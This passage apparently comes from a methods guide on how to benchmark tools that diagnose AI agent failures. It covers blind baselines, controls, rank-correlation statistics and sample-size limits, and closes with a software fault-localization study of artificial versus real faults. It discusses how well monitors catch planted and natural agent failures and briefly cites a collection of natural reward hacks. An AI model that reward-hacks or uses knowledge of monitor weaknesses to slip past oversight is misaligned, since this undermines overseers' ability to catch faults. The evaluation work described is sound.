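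They recommend comparing each tool with the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. The tester chooses the best rule on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and repeats this over many splits. Subtracting the rule's accuracy from the tool's gives what they call positional lift. Lift can also be divided by the gap between the rule's accuracy and 100%, but they advise against relying on that version when the gap is small. If a rule scores 96% on 110 runs, one more correct answer from the tool would close about a quarter of the gap.

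Subtracting the same baseline from every tool's score leaves their order unchanged, so chance correction is not needed to find the best tool on a single testbed where every tool is tested on the same cases. It matters for comparing scores between testbeds, and it also shows which tools do no better than a blind rule. The order among those tools is mostly noise, so including them can make two rankings seem to disagree.

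For detection, random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 at any length, but length alone can help predict whether a run failed. Using the number of steps as the score gave an AUROC of 0.716 on customer-service runs. Transcript length gave 0.740 on airline runs but 0.456 on retail runs, where failed runs were slightly shorter.

A control for length also has to allow for a curved relationship between length and failure. On software tasks, *CatchBench* started with a detector based on the size of an agent's run and added information about how the agent's steps depended on one another. This raised AUROC by 0.147 when the detector assumed a straight-line relationship between size and failure, but made no measurable difference when the detector could fit a curve.

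### Cases that a tool can't process

Suppose a testbed has 100 natural failures. An attribution method that needs both a wrong token and a right token can process 40 of them, while a monitor can process all 100. The table shows invented Hit@1 scores under three scoring rules.

| Rule | Attribution method | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Score each tool on the cases it can process | 28 of 40 (**70%**) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
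| Score both on the 40 shared cases | 28 of 40 (**70%**) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Score both on all cases and count unprocessed ones as misses | 28 of 100 (28%) | 55 of 100 (**55%**) |

The attribution method wins if the tester excludes the cases the method can't process and loses badly if they count as misses. A team that has to diagnose whatever goes wrong should count them as misses. Scores on the shared cases show only whether the attribution method is worth using when it works. The top row shouldn't decide a ranking because it compares scores on different cases. A tester should exclude a case only if it is unusable for every tool, for example because the log is corrupt.

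Xu and Gao counted every unusable answer as a miss, and Jin and colleagues counted a miss whenever a monitor reported no error in a failed run. But Jin and colleagues also excluded two of the shorter Who&When runs because the labelled error was in a program's output and their method considers only steps written by a model. Losing two runs hardly matters there, but the same restriction could remove most of the cases in a long-context testbed, where the cause of a failure is often a retrieved document or an email.

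In detection, a tool that crashes raises no alarm, which is a miss on a failed run but the correct result on a harmless one. A tool that crashes on every long transcript could therefore have a very low false-alarm rate, so the tester should report how many failed runs and how many harmless runs each tool couldn't process.

### Controls

Any table of results should include separate rows for the blind rules. MASPrism found the cause in 33.87% of the shorter Who&When runs, about twice the rate of either random guessing or always naming the first step. On Who&When Pro, where testers planted the errors, it scored 10.87%, compared with 25.69% for random guessing. Without the random-guessing row, a reader would see that the tool scored poorly but not that it did worse than chance.

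A word-based classifier, like the one for checking needles, is also a useful control. Xu and Gao trained one to score each step using only that step's words. In Who&When Pro, it found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and, using only the agent's written reasoning, in 95.2% of runs of another. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors in the first system. A tool with a perfect score on the first system might have checked each step against the rest of the run or relied on the same wording as the classifier.

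When the control is good but not perfect, scoring the tools on the cases the control misses helps. On another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a similar classifier each found 82 of 163 errors. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, so it was clearly detecting something else. It also missed 46 that the classifier found.

As a further control for tools that use a model's internals, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and checking whether the tool still finds something. The paper takes its name from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to them.

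If the tester makes $B$ random copies and the tool does at least as well on $m$ of them as on the real model, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies and no matches, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a small language model. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers can preserve information about which words a text contains, and that may be enough to tell many positive reviews from negative ones.

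The same could happen with planted failures, since the wording of a needle would also survive randomisation. To check, a tester can run the transcripts through randomised copies of the agent's model and train the same kind of probe on each. If these probes do as well as the original, the original is probably detecting wording. It might still be a useful detector, but a word-based classifier would probably do the same job without access to the model.

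For an attribution method, the tester can check whether the same passages rank highest in a copy of the model with random weights. This control doesn't work for monitors, because a monitor with random weights can't write a verdict. A better test of whether a monitor needs the whole transcript is to show it only part, such as one step at a time.

### Equal tuning, data and cost

Using the same settings for every tool doesn't make a comparison fair. *CatchBench* tried several ways of prompting its monitors. Qwen3-32B found the faulty step in 34.9% of runs when it received the whole transcript at once, but in 12.7% when it had to narrow down the location by repeatedly halving the transcript, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. Mistral Small did better with halving, at 21.4% against 13.5% with the whole transcript.

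Each tool should get the same number of attempts to find good settings, on cases from neither testbed. The tester then uses the chosen settings for both planted and natural failures. If a monitor had one prompt for planted failures and another for natural ones, a change in its rank could come from the difference in prompts.

Tools that need training should learn from the same cases, and versions of one task should not appear in both the training and test sets. Published tables often don't meet these conditions. Tools should also receive the same information about each case. Jin and colleagues included the correct answer to the agent's task in the monitors' prompts, but MASPrism did not receive it. Knowing the answer could make an error much easier to spot, and users reporting a natural failure often won't have it.

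Reported running times should cover every step from the raw transcript to the diagnosis. Jin and colleagues report 0.11 to 8.28 milliseconds per run for ReCast and 2.88 to 30.50 seconds for monitors. But ReCast's figure leaves out the time a separate 27-billion-parameter model takes to read the transcript and produce the activations. Naagarajan and Streif can fairly leave that step out because their detector uses activations that the agent's own model computes anyway. The detector then takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor.

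## Measuring agreement from few natural failures

A tester scores the tools on each testbed and ranks them from best to worst. Suppose five tools rank A, B, C, D, E on planted failures and B, A, D, C, E on natural ones, so A and B have swapped places, as have C and D. The tester then needs to measure how well the two rankings agree and estimate how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

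Kendall's tau compares the orders one pair of tools at a time. A pair is concordant if the same tool is ahead on both testbeds and discordant if the lead changes. If $n$ tools form $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs, then

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five tools form ten pairs. Only A–B and C–D are discordant in the example, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Tau equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance that a random pair has the same order in both lists (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008, *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*). A tau of 0.6 therefore means that the two testbeds order 80% of the pairs the same way. Unrelated rankings agree on half the pairs on average, which gives a tau of zero.

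Spearman's rho depends on how far each tool moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of tool $i$, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four tools move by one place and E doesn't move, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Rho squares the differences in rank, so longer moves count for more. If the natural order were B, C, A, D, E, with A falling two places, tau would still be 0.6 but rho would drop to 0.7. A reader can't compare one study's rho with another's tau, since the original two orders give a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6.

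Small samples often leave two tools with the same score. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that tau has two versions for this. Tau-a keeps tied pairs in the denominator, which suits a comparison with a known true order. Tau-b suits two orders that are both estimates, as they are here. *LexRubric* (2026) gives it as

$$\tau_b=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{(n_c+n_d+t_1)(n_c+n_d+t_2)}}$$

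where $t_1$ counts the pairs that tie only on the first testbed and $t_2$ those that tie only on the second. If A and B had tied on the natural failures, there would be eight concordant pairs, one discordant pair and one tie. Tau-a would be 0.70 and tau-b 0.74. For rho, tied tools share the average of their ranks, and the tester computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

### Giving more weight to the best tools

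A team that will use only one tool cares more about the order of A and B than about the order of D and E, but tau weights both pairs equally. Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight search systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One evaluation ranks them 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, and another 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Both rankings have a tau of 0.64, although only the second orders the top four systems correctly.

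Their alternative, AP correlation, goes down the list and checks each item only against the items above it:

$$\tau_{ap}=\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{c_i}{i-1}-1$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of items above position $i$ that also rank above the item at position $i$ in the reference order. An item near the top has few others above it, so each error there lowers the score more. The first evaluation scores 0.24 and the second 0.77.

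With the natural order as the reference, the planted order in the five-tool example has an AP correlation of 0.33. If only C and D had swapped, it would have been 0.83. Swapping A and B therefore lowers AP correlation by 0.5, but lowers tau by only 0.2. The extra weight on the top ranks is useful if A and B really differ, but it also makes AP correlation more sensitive to luck when the best two tools are nearly level.

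Tau can also look too low when two rankings disagree mainly about the items at the bottom. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, a score that also considers where the links come from. The top 20 pages were almost the same on both lists, but tau for the full lists was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, it was 0.31. Tools that do no better than guessing can lower tau in the same way. Vigna's weighted version of tau gives pairs of low-ranked items less influence and also handles ties.

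### Too few tools

With few tools, unrelated orders often agree by chance. A permutation test measures how often by keeping the planted order fixed, listing every possible natural order, and counting how many agree with the planted order at least as well as the observed one does. The share that do is the one-sided p-value.

Five tools can be ranked in 120 possible orders. One order has no discordant pairs, four have one, and nine have two, so 14 orders have a tau of 0.6 or higher. The p-value for a tau of 0.6 is therefore 14/120, or 0.12, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only eight orders have a rho of 0.8 or higher, so the p-value for a rho of 0.8 is 0.07. The tester should therefore also choose between tau and rho before seeing the results.

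The table shows how closely two orders must match to reach a one-sided p-value below 0.05. The thresholds for four or more tools come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient*.

| Tools | Possible orders | Discordant pairs allowed | Lowest tau that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Even a perfect match fails (1/6) | – |
| 4 | 24 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
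| 5 | 120 | 1 of 10 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 720 | 2 of 15 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 6 of 28 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 12 of 45 | 0.47 |

With four tools, the agreement between two rankings is statistically significant only if they match perfectly, which gives a p-value of 1/24. With five, the agreement is still significant if the rankings differ by swapping two adjacent tools. XYZ Homework's *Rank Randomization for Association* calculates the p-value for that case as 5/120, or 0.042. Naveed and colleagues compared only three tools, so no result could have been significant.

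These tests are one-sided, so they count only agreement as evidence. Anyone who would also count a reversed order as a finding needs a two-sided test, which doubles the p-values. In a two-sided test, no result can be significant with four tools, and only a perfect match or a complete reversal can be with five.

A small p-value shows only that the orders agree better than chance, and the agreement can still be poor. With 30 tools, a tau of 0.22 is enough to pass the permutation test, but 39% of pairs would be in opposite orders on the two testbeds. A tester also can't make up for a shortage of tools by counting ten prompts for the same monitor as ten tools. The prompts would probably rank close together on both testbeds, which conflicts with the test's assumption that every order is equally likely.

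The test also treats both rankings as exact, although each comes from a limited sample of cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compares how 12 models rank at forecasting on a benchmark with how they rank on real changes at companies. Rho was 0.92 (p = 0.0002), but it fell to 0.73 when just two of the real changes were left out. With 12 models, 0.73 is still strong evidence of some agreement between the rankings, but the drop shows how much rho depended on a few cases.

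### Too few failures

The second shortage is in the failures themselves. Suppose tool A truly finds the cause of 60% of natural failures and tool B finds 50%. In a small sample, B can still come out ahead. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true rates, the errors of the two tools are independent and the sample has $N$ failures, the chance of getting the wrong order is about

$$P(\text{wrong order})\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{|p_A-p_B|\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}}\right)$$

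where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyze tables, derives a similar formula for any score with roughly bell-shaped noise.

The sum under the root is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.49. For 40 cases, the typical error in the measured gap is $\sqrt{0.49/40}$, or 11 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of 10. The formula, which counts a tie as half an error, gives an 18% chance of the wrong order. B comes out ahead about 15% of the time and ties with A about 6% of the time.

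| True hit rates | 40 failures | 100 failures | 400 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 33% | 24% | 8% |
| 60% and 50% | 18% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 60% and 45% | 9% | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 3% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

With 55 natural failures, Xu and Gao would rank two tools with a ten-point gap in the wrong order about 14% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 130 failures. For a five-point gap, with tools at 55% and 50%, it would take about 540, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of failures needed.

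### Scoring both tools on the same cases

Using the same failures for both tools can make the comparison more precise. Cases that both tools get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap between them. What matters is the share $b$ that only A gets right and the share $c$ that only B gets right. The quantity under the root, 0.49 in the example, becomes

$$b+c-(b-c)^2$$

The table keeps the true rates at 60% and 50% and changes only how much the tools' successes overlap.

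| Overlap | Only A right | Only B right | Wrong order, 40 failures | Wrong order, 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same failures | 15% | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Independent | 30% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Mostly different failures | 50% | 40% | 25% | 14% |

Two monitors built on similar models probably belong in the first row. Pairing may help much less when the tools come from different families. GPT-4.1 and the word-based classifier that Xu and Gao tested on AFTraj each found 46 errors that the other missed. If their successes were independent, we would expect each to find about 41 such errors, so they overlapped slightly less than they would by chance. For tools like these, testing on the same cases keeps the comparison fair but doesn't make it more precise.

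These calculations use a bell-curve approximation, which is fine for planning but less reliable for reporting results from small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also gives an interval of zero width when a model gets every question right, even though its true score is still uncertain.

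Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests. The simplest version first treats every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. If A finds 24 of 40 causes and B finds 20, this gives an 81% chance that A is truly better. That calculation ignores whether both tools were tested on the same cases. If they were, and A alone was right on six cases and B alone on two, a similar calculation using only those eight gives 91%. Either figure is more useful than reporting only that A scored 60% and B 50%.

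### Failures that come from the same task

Forty failures provide less information if many come from the same task. Suppose a tester reran ten tasks until each had produced four failures. If a monitor beats a probe on one of a task's failures, it will probably beat it on the other three, because all four involve much the same documents and mistakes.

If each task contributes $m$ failures and the gap between two tools has a correlation of $r$ within a task, the sample is worth about

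$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent failures. With four failures per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 failures are worth 16. Two tools with true rates of 60% and 50% would then come out in the wrong order 28% of the time instead of 18%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with several questions about each passage of text. A standard correction for this clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clustering was accurate at every size they tried.

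### How noise lowers the measured agreement

Since each small sample scrambles the order a little, two testbeds can disagree even if the tools truly rank the same on both. Suppose the five tools have true hit rates of 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40% on both testbeds, and the tester has 800 planted failures and 40 natural ones. *STRABLE* derives the expected tau between two independent samples. When they differ in size, it is the average over all pairs of tools of

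$$(2q_1-1)(2q_2-1)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that each testbed puts the pair in the right order. For this example the average is 0.58, assuming that the tools' errors are independent. The tau of 0.6 between A, B, C, D, E and B, A, D, C, E is therefore about what a tester should expect from two testbeds in perfect true agreement.

The same effect complicates comparisons between published benchmarks. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.99 between the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, but only about 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024 and the others. It attributes the lower values to AIME's unusual difficulty. That may be right, but each AIME exam has only 15 problems, and the rankings from a test that small would agree less with the others even if it measured the same ability.

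Statisticians call this loss of agreement attenuation. It depends on the reliability of each testbed, which is the share of the variation in the tools' scores that reflects true differences between them:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{tools}}}{V_{\text{tools}}+V_{\text{noise}}}$$

The variance of the five true hit rates is 62.5 squared percentage points. The noise adds about 61 with 40 failures and 3 with 800. The natural testbed therefore has a reliability of about 0.5 and the planted one about 0.95. The observed correlation is then roughly

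$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

If the two testbeds truly agreed perfectly, the measured correlation would still be only $\sqrt{0.95\times0.5}$, or about 0.69. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the natural testbed, so planting another thousand failures would hardly help. The formula is meant for correlations between scores, but it is a reasonable guide to rho. It doesn't apply directly to tau, and the *STRABLE* formula is more suitable there.

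The formula also assumes that noise in the two testbeds is independent. Matched pairs may break this assumption. If a natural failure and its planted counterpart both involve an unusually clear set of meeting notes, the same tool may score well on both by chance, which makes the testbeds seem to agree more than they do. Li and Ni (2026) met a similar problem in *Measured or Real?* when they compared two scores of how hard an image is for a model to learn, because both scores came from the same training runs and shared some noise. In a simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated agreement by 0.15. Li and Ni avoided this by taking the two scores from different runs. A tester could likewise compare the natural failures from half the tasks with the planted counterparts from the other half.

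### Estimating reliability from a split sample

Nobody knows the tools' true hit rates, so the tester has to estimate reliability from the data. One way is to split the natural failures randomly into two halves, keeping failures from the same task together. The tester scores every tool on each half, computes the correlation between the two sets of scores, and averages that correlation over many random splits.

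This average describes a testbed of half the size. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the full size:

$$\text{reliability}_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

In the example, two halves of 20 failures should have a correlation of about 0.34, which converts to 0.51 for all 40.

A tester might then correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the five tools, this would raise rho from 0.8 to 0.8/0.69, or 1.16, which is impossible. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such a result as 1.0, but here that would mean reporting perfect agreement from 40 failures and two swaps.

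Li and Ni show that the correction can be unstable because it divides by an estimate that may be close to zero. When they applied it to their difficulty scores for 100 classes of images, with about 500 images in each, they got correlations above 1 in absolute value for 70 classes. In one simulation with low reliability, cutting impossible values back to 1 still left a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without the correction.

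They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper end of each one's plausible range in the divisor. With 500 items in the comparison, this more than halved the error. With 20 items and low reliability, the rule allowed no correction 94% of the time. Here the items are diagnostic tools, and a comparison may have only five or six. In the example, the rule would barely allow a correction, which would raise rho from 0.80 to about 0.86.

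For most comparisons of diagnostic tools, it is therefore better to report the uncorrected figure alongside both reliabilities. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) offers a method that works better in small samples for computing an interval for a corrected correlation, but with so few tools the interval is likely to be very wide.

Another check avoids the division. The tester repeatedly draws 40 of the 800 planted failures and measures how well the order on those 40 agrees with the full planted order. *BenchBrowser* (2026) uses similar checks to find the highest agreement that a small set of benchmark questions allows. If 40 planted failures usually agree with the full set at a tau of about 0.6, a tau of 0.6 with 40 natural failures is no evidence that natural and planted failures rank the tools differently. The check works best if the gaps between tools are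 about equally large on both testbeds. If planting widens the gaps, 40 planted failures will rank the tools more reliably than 40 natural ones, and ordinary noise will look like disagreement.

### What the ranking is meant to cover

Testing on more failures reduces only the noise from which failures were sampled. A monitor's score also depends on its prompt, and a probe's score depends on its training data and the layer it reads. When a team compares two finished tools, these choices are part of each tool, but they are another source of noise if the team wants to know whether probes generally beat monitors.

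*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Across agent benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, because some models did better with one scaffold and some with another. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1.

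Adapted to diagnostic tools, their formula for unlimited cases is

$$\text{highest reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{tools}}}{V_{\text{tools}}+V_{\text{setup}}/k}$$

where $V_{\text{setup}}$ is the variance that comes from how well each tool suits a particular setup, and $k$ is the number of setups per tool. Suppose the variance between tools is 62.5, as before, and the setup variance is 30. With one prompt or training recipe for each tool, reliability can never exceed 0.68. With three, it could reach 0.86.

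The number of sources also matters. Hardy and colleagues project that, when the aim is to rank models across varied tasks, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This suggests that ten natural failures from each of four sources would give a better general ranking than 40 from one source, although they would provide less information about any single source.

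### Resampling both testbeds

The tester can combine most of these sources of uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the data. For matched testbeds, it works as follows.

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many tasks as the original. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all. Each task brings all its natural failures, their planted counterparts and every tool's results.
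2. Recompute every tool's score on both testbeds, put the tools in order on each, and calculate tau between the two orders.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the tau values and, for each pair of tools, how often its order on each testbed reverses.

If the planted failures have no natural counterparts, the tester resamples the two testbeds separately. Either way, the tool rankings on both testbeds have to vary across resamples. The interval in *RehearsalBench* reflects uncertainty about the real cases but keeps the benchmark ranking fixed, so it is probably too narrow.

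Resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy, which tends to pull tau down when the observed agreement is high. In the five-tool example, if the natural scores of B, A, D, C and E were 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%, the average resampled tau would be about 0.45, compared with an observed value of 0.6. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for scores are too narrow in small samples. A tester with 40 failures should treat the interval for tau as a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

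The results for individual pairs are often more informative. With those natural scores and independent errors, neighboring tools would swap places in about 33% of resamples, tools two places apart in 18%, tools three places apart in 9%, and the top and bottom tools in 3%. If the tester counts a pair as separated only when it reverses in fewer than 5% of resamples, B and E are the only separated pair. The tools then form two overlapping groups, B, A, D and C in one and A, D, C and E in the other, because A, D and C can't be separated from either B or E.

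Even the result for B and E is doubtful, because testing ten pairs gives ten chances of a false finding. Dividing the significance threshold by ten is a simple correction, and no pair passes it. Li and Ni use a less crude method, which makes the pairs' intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to contain their true values at once.

They also have a useful rule for deciding whether two rankings really conflict. They compared language models separately with and without solved examples in the prompt. On 2,365 science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with two examples. Both intervals excluded zero, so the reversal was real. Averaging the results would have hidden the reversal and put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points.

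A tester can treat planted and natural failures in the same way. The order of two tools is stable if the same tool is clearly ahead on both testbeds, and reversed if a different tool is clearly ahead on each. Otherwise, the data don't show whether the order holds. This is the case for A and B in the example, because the 40 natural failures don't show which is better.

A tester would need about 1,200 natural failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point lead on natural failures, using a one-sided threshold of 5% and assuming independent errors and no correction for testing several pairs. Detecting a 20-point lead would take about 75. METR's search produced 103 natural reward hacks, so a collection of that size could confirm a large reversal but would usually miss a small one.

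## Results from software fault finding

Software engineers have tested whether artificial faults rank diagnostic tools as real faults do, using enough real faults to detect fairly small differences. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, ranked seven tools that locate bugs in code, first on 2,995 artificial faults and then on 310 real faults from the same programs. The tools that did best on the artificial faults were not the best on the real ones.

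### Seven tools on matched faults

Each tool takes a program with at least one failing test and lists the program's statements from most to least suspicious. Five of the tools (Tarantula, Ochiai, Op2, Barinel and DStar) use coverage, the record of which statements each test runs. They treat a statement as suspicious if failing tests often run it and passing tests rarely do. Ochiai, for example, gives statement $s$ the score

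$$S(s)=\frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f+p)}}$$

where $f$ and $p$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run $s$, and $F$ is the total number of failing tests. If a program has two failing tests and both run a statement that no passing test runs, the statement scores 1. If six passing tests also run it, it scores 0.5.

The other two tools, MUSE and Metallaxis, make small edits to each statement, such as changing a plus to a minus, and rerun the tests after every edit. MUSE looks for edits that make a failing test pass. Metallaxis also counts edits that only change how the test fails, for example by changing the error message. Both tools resemble leave-one-out attribution, which also changes one piece at a time and measures the effect. They are also slow, needing over 100,000 hours of processor time for this study.

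The real faults came from Defects4J, a collection of bugs that developers had found and fixed in open-source Java programs. To make each artificial fault, Pearson and colleagues took the fixed version of a program and made one small edit to a statement that the fix had changed. They kept only the artificial faults that made at least one of the developers' tests fail. On average, each real fault had about ten artificial counterparts in the same statements.

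This matching excluded 85 of the 395 real faults. Nine had fixes that only deleted code, so there was no statement left to edit. Another 28 had no usable artificial counterpart, and the analysis of the other 48 didn't finish in time.

The table gives each tool's mean score, which is the position of the faulty statement in the tool's list divided by the number of statements in the program. A score of 0.04 means a developer would read 4% of the statements before reaching the fault, so lower is better.

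| Tool | Method | Artificial faults (rank) | Real faults (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | Editing | 0.0432 (1) | 0.0753 (6) |
| Op2 | Coverage | 0.0503 (2) | 0.0476 (5) |
| DStar | Coverage | 0.0510 (3) | 0.0404 (1) |
| Ochiai | Coverage | 0.0514 (4) | 0.0405 (2) |
| Barinel | Coverage | 0.0562 (5) | 0.0416 (3) |
| Tarantula | Coverage | 0.0569 (6) | 0.0429 (4) |
| MUSE | Editing | 0.0781 (7) | 0.2061 (7) |

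Metallaxis fell from first on artificial faults to sixth on real ones, and DStar rose from third to first. Pearson and colleagues don't give a rank correlation for the two orders, but these scores imply a Spearman's rho of 0.11 and a Kendall's tau of 0.14. If the real order were random, it would agree with the artificial one at least this well 39% of the time.

Even this weak agreement depends on MUSE, which came last both times. Without it, tau is −0.20. But every pair that changed order included Metallaxis or Op2, so the other four coverage tools kept the same order among themselves.

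All five coverage tools scored better on the real faults than on the artificial ones, while both editing tools scored worse, so the real faults weren't simply harder.

### Ten published claims

Earlier studies, which relied mostly on artificial faults, had made ten claims about which of two tools was better. Pearson and colleagues tested each claim on both artificial and real faults. The numbers in the table are effect sizes, which measure the gap between two tools relative to how much that gap varies from fault to fault. Researchers usually consider values below 0.2 negligible.

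| Published claim | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai beats Tarantula | Supported (0.23) | Not significant (0.10) |
| DStar beats Tarantula | Supported (0.24) | Not significant (0.10) |
| Op2 beats Tarantula | Supported (0.23) | Not significant (0.09) |
| Barinel beats Tarantula | Supported (0.05) | Not significant (0.06) |
| DStar beats Ochiai | Supported (0.12) | Not significant (0.02) |
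| Op2 beats Ochiai | Supported (0.08) | Reversed (0.14) |
| Metallaxis beats Ochiai | Supported (0.04) | Reversed (0.20) |
| Barinel beats Ochiai | Reversed (0.25) | Not significant (0.09) |
| MUSE beats Op2 | Reversed (0.12) | Reversed (0.80) |
| MUSE beats Tarantula | Reversed (0.09) | Reversed (0.86) |

Seven of the ten claims held on the artificial faults, though only three with more than a negligible effect. None held on the real faults, where four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference. Pearson and colleagues conclude that artificial faults are not useful for predicting which tool will be best on real ones.

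That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the table justifies. Both claims in favor of MUSE also failed on the artificial faults, so the results on the two testbeds agree for those pairs. Only two pairs, Op2–Ochiai and Metallaxis–Ochiai, have a different significant winner on each testbed. Most of the six insignificant results are near-ties. For example, the 95% interval for the gap between DStar and Ochiai runs from −0.001 to 0.001, so the choice between them hardly matters.

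The larger number of artificial faults could also have made small differences statistically significant. Pearson and colleagues checked this by averaging the scores of the artificial faults corresponding to each real fault, which gave both sets the same number of data points. They report that the results for artificial faults remained significant.

*Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016), a longer version of the study with slightly more faults, gives detailed results that are less clear-cut. Three of the ten results on artificial faults lost significance after the averaging, including the leads of Op2 and Metallaxis over Ochiai. Because the averaging gives every real fault equal weight, Metallaxis's original lead seems to have come partly from real faults with many artificial counterparts. A tester who plants four needles for one natural failure and 40 for another could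 create the same distortion.

After this correction, none of the ten pairs shows a clear reversal. There is stronger evidence that the editing tools did worse against the coverage tools on real faults than on planted ones. Metallaxis went from roughly level with Ochiai to clearly behind it, and MUSE's deficit grew several times larger.

### Faults that a tool could undo

Many of the artificial faults were unusually easy for the editing tools because a single edit could undo them. If a tester changes `a+b` to `a-b`, a tool that tries changing minus signs to plus signs will restore the original program, and every failing test will pass. Almost no real fault can be undone this way. MUSE did better than Op2 on 1,874 artificial faults and worse on 1,001, but on real faults it did better on 115 and worse on 193.

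Leave-one-out has the same advantage with a planted needle. The tester inserts one passage, so one of the method's removals exactly undoes the insertion. In a natural failure, there may be no single passage whose removal would have prevented the mistake. Similarly, 76% of real bug fixes in Defects4J change more than one statement.

This advantage can also mislead tool designers. When Pearson and colleagues relaxed MUSE's rule about which changes in a test's result count, the tool did worse on reversible artificial faults but much better on real ones. A developer who tuned MUSE on reversible faults would have kept the stricter rule and missed the improvement on real faults.

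The editing tools also can't edit some statements. Deleting a `return`, for instance, may leave a program that won't compile. About 10% of the real faults involved such statements, which went to the bottom of the list. Artificial faults never had this problem, because the tester made each one by editing a statement. Contrastive attribution similarly can't be used on many natural failures, because they lack the pair of tokens it needs.

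In 30% of cases, the real fix added code that the developer had left out, so no existing statement was wrong. Pearson and colleagues identified every place where the missing code could go and accepted any of them as a correct answer. A safety rule lost in compaction presents the same difficulty, and a tester could accept the summary that replaced the rule as a correct answer.

### The effect of the measure and the type of fault

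The tools' order also depends on how the scores are averaged. In the longer version of the study, Pearson and colleagues also ranked the seven tools from 1 to 7 on each fault and averaged the ranks. By this measure, MUSE was first on artificial faults and last on real ones, while Metallaxis rose from second to first. The six tools other than MUSE kept the same order, apart from ties. Tau between the two orders, adjusted for ties, is 0.35 for all seven tools and 0.93 without MUSE.

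Metallaxis does well on mean rank because it wins more often than it loses, and mean rank doesn't reflect the size of a loss. It beat Ochiai on 168 real faults and lost on 124, but some of its losses were so large that they badly worsened its mean score. Metallaxis and DStar were equally useful for developers who will read only ten statements, since each put a faulty statement in its top ten for 39% of the real faults.

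Agreement also varied by fault type. The table gives tau for the rankings by mean score, calculated from the scores in the longer version.

| Type of real fault | Tau between artificial and real orders |
|---|---|
| One line, no missing code | 0.20 |
| Several lines, no missing code | 0.68 |
| Several lines, some code missing | −0.20 |

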